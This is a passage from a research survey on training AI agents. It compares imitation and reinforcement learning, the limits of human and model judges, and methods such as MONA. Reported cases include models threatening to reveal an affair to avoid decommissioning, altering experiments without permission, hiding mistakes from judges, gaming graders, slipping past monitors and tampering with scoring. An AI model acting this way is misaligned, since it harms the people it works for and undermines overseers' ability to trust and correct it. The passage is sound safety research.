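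BudgetMix draws a different turn limit for each training task, from a tenth of the normal limit to all of it, and tells the agent how many turns remain. This improved results under the short limit without reducing them under the full one, and it largely stopped the decline in single actions. The weakness therefore comes partly from always training with plenty of turns. This weakness matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment the shop can't get back, because better recovery can't undo them.

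Because the comparison is with the original model, which had not cloned demonstrations of these tasks, it doesn't show that practice teaches recovery better than imitation does. Demonstrations can include mistakes and repairs too. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents learned to use a command line by imitating demonstrations of different lengths. On 36 tasks that the researchers analysed by hand, agents trained on the shortest demonstrations made and then repaired an error in 27 successful attempts, and agents trained on the longest did so in 42. Successes in which the agent avoided the error also rose, from 42 to 54, so the longer demonstrations seem to have helped with more than recovery.

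### Cloning and practice compared directly

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, compared cloning, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two on the same web tasks. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and the demonstrations were successful runs by the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks came from MiniWoB++, a set of small exercises on web pages, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software. The table gives success rates on new versions of the training tasks and on entirely new tasks.

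| Training | MiniWoB++, new versions | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new versions | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Cloning | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

Cloning beat reinforcement learning on both benchmarks, most clearly on WorkArena, where the untrained student rarely earned a reward to learn from. Adding practice after cloning improved on cloning alone, although the gain on new WorkArena tasks is small enough to be due to chance. On MiniWoB++, the combination matched the best result from pure cloning on new tasks with about 55% of the computation, including that used to produce the demonstrations. Even with practice, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained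 completely unsolved.

These results favour starting with demonstrations, but they are a weak test of whether errors accumulate. Good policies finish the MiniWoB++ tasks in two to five steps and the WorkArena tasks in three to ten. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete ten steps without a mistake in about 90% of attempts. Vattikonda and colleagues didn't vary task length, so their comparison doesn't show whether practice becomes more valuable as tasks get longer.

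## Whether people can judge or demonstrate long tasks

A good agent finishes a WorkArena task in three to ten steps, so a person could easily watch every click or demonstrate the task themselves. Both are harder when the work takes a professional most of a day. Demonstrators also have to be able to do the task, while judges only have to recognise when it has been done well.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

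People can easily judge a task when success is visible, as with the simulated robot's backflips, but judging is harder when looking at the result doesn't reveal its quality. To find out whether a set of accounts omits a debt, an auditor may have to go back through the invoices, which is much of the work of preparing the accounts.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how long it takes to judge professional work. Experienced people in 44 occupations supplied the tasks, which took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the finished documents without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour, so judging the work was several times faster than doing it. It was still far slower than comparing clips of robots, which contractors could do about 800 times an hour. The judges were qualified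 to do the work themselves, so the study doesn't show whether an outsider could have judged it.

The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers. The calculation used for the labellers implies that each expert was right about 82% of the time.

These experts judged documents, not the steps that produced them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) studied how whole runs are judged. Annotators wrote pairs of computer tasks that differed in one important requirement, and recorded themselves doing both. Swapping the two recordings produced runs that looked complete but didn't satisfy the instruction. In one, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly. The median item had 121 steps.

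The 850 recordings lasted 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each. Reviewers needed 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each, to confirm that the swapped versions failed. The recording time leaves out any planning the annotators did beforehand, but checking the tasks clearly didn't take much less time than doing them. The unswapped versions were even harder to judge. Reviewers had doubts about 462 of the 850 and couldn't resolve them for 327, although in every case a person had set out to do exactly what the instruction asked.

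### A judge who sees only part of the run

Judges may save time by looking at only part of a run, such as its log or closing message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF then rewards. They assume that the judge forms a belief about what happened and ranks runs by their expected value under that belief:

apparent value of a run = average true value of the runs the judge thinks possible, given what the judge saw

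Standard RLHF treats these rankings as if the judge had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise apparent value.

Suppose the refund agent refunds the wrong charge in 10% of runs. A correct refund is worth 1, a wrong refund that nobody mentions is worth 0, and one that the agent admits and fixes the next day is worth 0.6. The judge reads only the closing messages and assumes that a cheerful one is true 90% of the time, so the judge values a run with a cheerful message at 0.9. The table compares a policy that admits its mistakes with one that sends the cheerful message every time.

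| Average per run | Admits mistakes | Hides mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Apparent value | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Overestimate by the judge | 0 | 0.09 |
| Underestimate by the judge | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Training would favour the policy that hides its mistakes. That policy appears more valuable whenever the judge trusts more than 60% of messages reporting success. Trusting these messages doesn't make the judge especially gullible, since 90% of the ones this policy sends are true.

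Lang, Foote and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the alternative and increases the judge's average overestimate. They also define overjustification, in which a policy reduces the judge's underestimate but performs worse. For example, an agent could attach the account's full transaction history to every message. If the judge then knows that the refund was correct, but the clutter lowers the run's true value from 1 to 0.95, the apparent value rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

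Their main theorem concerns cases where what happened fully determines what the judge sees. Take a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and compare it with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

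The first policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left side is larger for it. The right side can be larger only if the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. The result also applies to DPO.

The theorem describes what training rewards when comparisons are unlimited, not how often real agents learn to hide things. If developers knew what judges believed had happened in a run, they could correct for it by treating each ranking as a judgment of the run the judge imagined. In four small simulated cases of software installation, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. Lang, Foote and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the rankings in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the right reward. A successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not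 the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could show how much the judge would mind.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this correction by describing a judge's belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems present. The approach is still theoretical, and according to the paper, nobody has a full list of the features people use.

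### Judges with three or ten minutes

Judges who can see everything may still not have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different reward models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

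Training barely changed how often the models were right, but human judges approved their answers more often. The table gives the judges' overall error rates and the share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
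| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, which failed the judge's first test.

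Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The question-answering model was trained on stories cut so short that 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward models hadn't received the stories at all. About a third of the programming problems were cut off too. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer language model and the general reward model, this time giving both the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

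They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. But a reward model without access to the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds. This is an extreme case of partial observation, so the experiment is poor evidence about RLHF with well-informed judges. It is more relevant to an agent whose judge reads its closing message without checking the payment system.

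### Model judges and the record of what happened

Because human judging is expensive, developers often use language models as judges. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on simulated airline and retail customer service, which is close to the refund task. When a judge read the same transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database on only 56.2% of the 2,160 conversations, so a judge can repeat the same verdict and still be wrong.

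Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely. The model judge passed at least ten of these 11 runs, even when it had the policy document or the complete transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When it had the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

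A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. The number of cases is small, and the program relied on the benchmark to specify which tasks called for a change. A real shop would have to work that out for itself. The program would also pass the faulty refund run, because a refund was due and the agent made one. Catching that mistake requires checking which charge the agent refunded.

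Im also tested safeguards that reviewed the evidence before the agent changed anything, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because they relied on a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Missing information can therefore make a judge too strict as well as too trusting.

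Longer runs are harder for models to judge too. On the most difficult *AgentHorizon* items, the best judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 72% of successful runs and rejected 90% of failed ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models judging single steps miss small errors in long texts, and sometimes fault correct steps for breaking rules that don't exist.

### Grading by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has graded models on tasks its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

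They count 65% as a failure, because an employee who submitted such work would have to revise it. In one task, which was to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge who read only the write-up could easily have believed that finding.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

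Replacing human judges with models could also introduce a bias, because earlier studies cited by Im found that model judges favour their own output. Such a bias could matter even for a grader like the one in *GDPval*, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five points less than experts agreed with each other. Random disagreements largely average out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent preference for a model's own kind of work does not. If a model ranked its own cluttered charts above a designer's clear ones, training on its rankings would produce more cluttered charts.

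### Making long runs easier to judge

Written rubrics break a large judgement into smaller ones. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI used them to grade computer-use agents item by item, citing the steps that supported each decision. Two graders working separately agreed on whether an agent had completed the whole task in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent. Agreement in *GDPval* was only 71%, but the difference overstates the benefit of rubrics, because deciding whether a task is complete is easier than deciding which of two reports is better, and graders often agree by chance if most runs fail. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was still between 0.77 and 0.88.

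A rubric that averages its items can also give a high score to work with a fatal mistake. The faulty refund run would pass the items on finding the charges, confirming the duplicates and writing politely, and could score 80% despite refunding the wrong order. Epoch avoids this by accepting only work that meets every criterion.

Other proposals give the judge help. Wen and colleagues list several kinds: a model can split up the task, write test cases, criticise the work, or debate it with another model in front of the judge. They note that most studies of such aids hadn't tried them on subtle, misleading errors. *AgentHorizon* gave models judging agent runs tools for searching a recording and opening selected screenshots. The tools raised GPT-5.5's score, the average of its accuracy on successful and failed runs, from 68.6% to 80.9%. They lowered the score of the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B from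 77.6% to 70.4%, apparently because it looked for evidence in the wrong places. We don't yet know whether people would judge better with the same tools.

Judges can also rate short segments. People did this successfully for DeepMind's agents in the simulated playhouse, where picking up the right object is visible progress. In software, though, a mistake may not show until much later. The graders in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* therefore marked both the step that caused a failure and the step where the agent first recognised it. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) treats such human markings as approximate regions, since a model judge that points to a later symptom may still have found something useful. All 73 runs in its test were failures, so the test can't show how often the judge would find fault with a good run.

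### When no person does the task better

Demonstrators can also demonstrate only part of a task. An expert who couldn't complete a week-long project alone may still be able to correct one step or finish a run that an agent started. Lauffer and colleagues' takeover runs and the corrections in SCoRe both improved agents this way, but the experts in those experiments were stronger models, so the results don't show that people can supply partial demonstrations for tasks beyond their own ability.

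Training on demonstrations requires a demonstrator who is better than the model, and this is becoming a practical limit. In *GDPval*, experts rated 47.6% of the documents by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, as good as or better than a professional's. Human demonstrations could still have improved the model on the remaining tasks, if someone could identify them.

Suppose a developer keeps a human demonstration only when a judge prefers it to the model's attempt, and the judge is right 82% of the time. If the person did better on half of the tasks, 82% of the demonstrations kept will be improvements. If the person did better on only a tenth, about a third will be, because the judge wrongly keeps more demonstrations from the other nine-tenths than it rightly keeps from that tenth. Training the model to imitate the kept demonstrations would then mostly teach it to do worse.

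Ranking can remain useful for longer than demonstrations, because a judge can compare two of the model's attempts without being able to match either. But this works only while the judge can tell which is better, and on long tasks that may require nearly as much expertise as doing the work.

Demonstrations can also convey local requirements that even a very capable model has no way of knowing. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. An employee who demonstrated that task now would mainly be teaching the model Epoch's house style.

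## How each training signal shapes an agent's conduct

Training affects an agent's honesty and restraint as well as its skill. An agent that handles refunds, for example, could finish faster by using a manager's login or by telling the customer it had checked something it hadn't. Whether it does either depends partly on what its training rewarded and partly on which situations the training covered.

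### Chat training and staged dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes acted in seriously harmful ways in fictional scenarios. In one, an agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause and tested remedies in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

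Researchers considered three explanations for Claude 4's bad behaviour in agent scenarios. The training meant to shape its behaviour might have rewarded such conduct by mistake, bad habits might have spread from its training in other skills, or its safety training might have had gaps. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of RLHF on ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough for models that people used mainly for chatting. The researchers suggest that in the agent scenarios, Claude 4 fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a scenario about sabotaging research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

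The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that conduct kept improving when they gave models further reinforcement learning. But that test used a smaller model and only environments that targeted harmlessness, so it is weak evidence on whether training in skills such as programming contributed. Better safety data also improved conduct, but it might have done so whatever the original cause.

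### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. It chose the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The team first tried demonstrations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined. The rate of harmful behavior fell only to 15%. The results were even worse when they chose the transcripts with the preference model, which is the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude itself, judged conduct poorly in such situations.

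The researchers then changed the demonstrations by giving the assistant extra instructions while generating the transcripts, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still declined the harmful option, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. With the best set of instructions, the harmful rate fell to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

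In *Watch and Learn*, adding reasons to demonstrations of computer use improved results by only a point or two. Reasons may matter more in these dilemmas because the demonstrated action is often just to carry on with ordinary work. For example, a recording of a clerk who never borrows the manager's login doesn't show whether the clerk considered doing so.

Training an agent on scenarios that closely resemble a test can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

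### Advice that carried over from chat

The most efficient dataset consisted of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. It contained no agent scenarios. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to shut off without staff approval. Claude explains the risks on both sides, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

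Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the harmful rate as much as the 85 million tokens of agent scenarios had. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. So some lessons from chat carry over to agents, although the ordinary chats in Claude 4's RLHF had prepared it badly for work as an agent.

The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewriting, the harmful rate was 19%, barely better than before the training. By contrast, leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the harmful rate only to 2%.

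These datasets were all demonstrations, so the experiments don't compare demonstration with ranking. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The range of the data and the quality of the explanations in the answers seem to have affected conduct in these dilemmas more than the kind of signal did.

The team also varied the reinforcement learning environments. The original ones were mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request, with little or no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the users' requests unchanged. None of the tools were useful for the requests, yet the model improved slightly faster on the agent scenarios. The tools may account for only part of this gain, because the system prompts changed too.

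Another approach was to continue pretraining before ordinary fine-tuning, using synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well instead of conversations or recorded tasks. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate test, the benefit of the documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

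Kutasov and colleagues set out several limits:

- The methods can't replace well-designed rewards, and might not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.
- The tests cover a finite set of situations, so Claude could still behave badly in others.
- Most experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the methods may work less well on more capable ones.
- The team doesn't fully understand why some of the methods work, for example why documents teach the constitution better than chats do.
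- Other developers may get different results with their own models and training systems.

The second limit has already proved important. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for simulated workplace scenarios that would produce new failures. In one scenario, many models, including later versions of Claude, objected to an experiment and blocked or altered it without permission, though most of them told the team what they had done. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the results don't show how often these happen in ordinary use.

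### Siding with the grader

Rewarding results creates a different risk. If the refund agent borrows a manager's login and refunds the right charge, a program that checks only the account will give it a full score. Training then makes the agent more likely to borrow the login again, although nobody intended that.

An agent might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader checks and deliver that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intent. More training on such tasks can't separate the two either, since both earn the same reward.

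The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing what different authorities prefer.
2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. A second copy trained on documents that reversed the two preferences.
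3. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

A model that follows the grader will break the promise more often in the first copy, and one that follows OpenAI's leadership will break it more often in the second. Changing only the belief about the grader would give an ambiguous result, because the model might infer that its developers want the same thing. The documents describe what people and graders reward but don't show how AI models respond, so the model has no example of that response to copy.

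The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

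| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership values honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership values completion |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

Højmark and colleagues usually measure such differences in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

gap = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

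p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two columns. The gap is about 0.7 for the earlier version and 4.2 for the late one, so swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two earlier in training and about 68 later. The choice was often explicit in the late model's written reasoning.

They also tested harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two authorities other than the grader disagreed, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to their grader, not to instructions in general.

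These versions of o3 were not finished products, and later safety training might have weakened the tendency, but it may not remove it. Measured the same way, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, moved an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* points out that this model had already had safety training. The comment also suggests that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an odd thing for OpenAI's leadership to want, which may have made it easier for models to ignore. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests moved 86 points.

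The results don't show that ranking is safer. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, so a chat model could in principle learn to seek high scores from it too. Earlier experiments found that RLHF can reward answers that merely persuade judges who can't check them. Højmark and colleagues didn't train the same model with each signal, so they couldn't test which one encourages reward-seeking more.

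### Varied training and general strategies

Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to describe mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, using the same amount of computation, will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

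If a developer spreads 1,000 training updates equally over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced by at most 100 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced by all 1,000. With a single environment, all 1,000 updates could reinforce either one.

This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that more varied safety training improves conduct, provided that variety strengthens whatever behavior earns reward in every environment. When every environment rewards honest work, honesty is also a strategy that works in all of them. But pleasing the grader would earn just as much, so researchers couldn't tell from a high score which strategy the agent had learned.

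### How often current agents cheat

Some cheating is visible in an agent's actions, whatever its motives. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with repeated runs. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. When one agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files, it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

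OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These figures don't show which training method produces the most honest agents, because the tracker measures only finished models. Developers combine demonstrations, rankings and outcome rewards, and the models also differ in size and safety training.

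Measured cheating rates also depend on the test. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI may have reduced cheating since then, but the two tests used different tasks. A low rate could also be partly due to models recognising that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and did what they thought the evaluators wanted to see.

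### Approving each step in advance

Crediting early actions with a later reward helps an agent learn to plan, but it can also teach the agent to prepare a deception several steps ahead. One way to reduce this risk is to limit how far back the credit extends.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training looks only one step ahead, while the overseer supplies the longer view. Instead of the discounted sum of rewards over the whole run, the objective for the first action becomes:

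R(s₀, a₀) + approval(s₀, a₀)

The same formula applies at each later step. Suppose the refund agent must first write a note saying which charge to refund, and a program then scores the refund 1 if it matches the note and 0 if it doesn't. A supervisor gives a precise note 0.9 and a vague one 0.7. The refund passes the program's check 70% of the time after a precise note, but always passes after a vague one, because almost any refund would match it. Without discounting, the average total is 1.6 for the precise note and 1.7 for the vague one, so ordinary training favours the vague note. MONA uses only the supervisor's scores to train the first step, so it favours the precise note.

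It is enough that vague notes earn no extra approval, even if the supervisor doesn't realise they are a way to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove the general point that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later ones.

### The MONA experiments

The team tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA in each. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash and two-step tasks.

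In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automated judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had deliberately weakened the starting model by telling it to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it tried during training.

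In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

Ordinary training taught the model to reveal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant, whose loan was supposed to be approved, the summary was neutral or favourable. For an English applicant with identical finances, it raised doubts about the same facts. The monitor caught almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

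The third environment was a simple grid world, where the agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole and collect two rewards. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, they could still find a planning distance at which it did the task without cheating.

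### Judging before or after the outcome

MONA's protection depends on approving an action based on a prediction, not on seeing what the action led to. In a variant of the loan task, the team scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The summaries again contained hidden signals, because hinting at nationality led to better decisions. IPR and CSO score an agent's actions by playing out the rest of the task, so using them would remove MONA's protection in the same way.

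This conflicts with the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which judges who saw the outcome stopped rewarding false promises. Farquhar and colleagues accept that showing judges the outcome helps against deception in a single reply. But they argue that rewarding observed outcomes becomes dangerous when a capable agent can arrange them over several steps, and that developers should use other methods against single-step deception, which MONA does not protect against. For example, a MONA agent could still write a program that simply lists the expected answers to its tests, or tell a supervisor whatever would win approval for its next action.

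MONA also limits what an agent can discover, because it keeps the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. They think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The agent could still outperform both its overseers and agents that only imitate people, since the overseer only has to recognise a good plan.

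The choice depends on how far developers trust their measure of success. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. But if Byrnes is right that nobody can yet write a safe reward for a very capable agent, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands may be a way of cheating. Developers can also compromise by taking results a few steps ahead into account during training, which usually improves performance but gives the agent more room to scheme.

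Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for most current systems, because developers can still detect and correct most cheating. They make an exception where even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also warn developers against rewarding an agent for the final result while penalising it whenever a monitor catches it, since the loan model learned to get past its monitor when trained this way. It is not yet known whether MONA would work on a software task with 64 turns. An overseer would have to judge the likely value of each turn without seeing where it led, and the steps would have to be small enough that no single one could do serious harm.

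## Whether agents need a new class of model

Nearly all the software agents discussed so far began as language models. Some researchers and companies think agents need a new class of model instead, one built to act. That phrase can refer to five different changes:

- a new architecture, meaning a different arrangement of the network's parts, such as a component that predicts how the world will respond to an action
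- new pretraining data, such as recordings of people using software in place of web text
- new outputs, such as mouse movements or robot movements in place of words
- a new training stage, added to a model that already exists
- learning that continues in use, so that the model's parameters keep changing after release

Developers already add training stages to language models, as Amazon's team did with its eight-stage recipe. Replacing the pretraining data is much riskier than adding stages, because the new model starts without the knowledge that a language model learns from text.

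### Large action models

In *Large Action Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue for a class of model that produces actions. In their example, a language model can recommend a jacket to a customer and explain how to order it, while a large action model (LAM) completes the purchase on the website. But the example compares a language model on its own with a model connected to agent software. In their experiment, the language model GPT-4o used the same agent software as the LAM and completed most of its tasks.

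The team, mostly at Microsoft, built a LAM for operating Microsoft Word. They started from Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in four phases:

1. The model learned to write plans from 76,672 tasks paired with step-by-step instructions. The tasks came from help pages, the how-to site WikiHow and search queries, and GPT-4o wrote more complicated versions of many of them.
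2. The model cloned successful runs. OpenAI's models had turned written plans into specific operations on sample documents, a program had carried these out, and GPT-4o had checked the results. This produced 2,192 successful runs, of which the team reserved 435 for testing.
3. The model attempted 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed and completed 496 of them. The team added these runs to the demonstrations and cloned the enlarged set.
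4. The team trained a reward model to give +1 to every step of a successful run and −1 to every step of a failed one. They then used PPO to adjust the policy on the 1,788 failed runs, without further practice in Word.

Models produced the demonstrations, and no phase used preference ranking. In the last phase, the reward also penalises the correct steps of a failed run, which is the simplest form of the credit assignment problem.

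The table shows the percentage of the 435 test tasks in which every step matched the recorded solution.

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| After learning to plan | 35.6 |
| After cloning successful runs | 76.8 |
| After adding its own successes | 79.3 |
| After training with the reward model | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o, without screenshots | 67.2 |

Cloning accounts for most of the improvement, while the last two phases together added 19 tasks. The comparison with GPT-4o favours the LAM because the recorded solutions came from the same process as its training data.

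A live test in Word was fairer, although GPT-4o acted as the judge. The LAM completed 71.0% of the tasks and GPT-4o completed 63.0% when both read a text description of the controls on screen. With screenshots as well, GPT-4o completed about 76%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the LAM's lead over text-only GPT-4o is probably real, but its deficit against GPT-4o with screenshots is less certain. The LAM took 30 seconds per task, compared with 86 for GPT-4o without screenshots and 96 with them.

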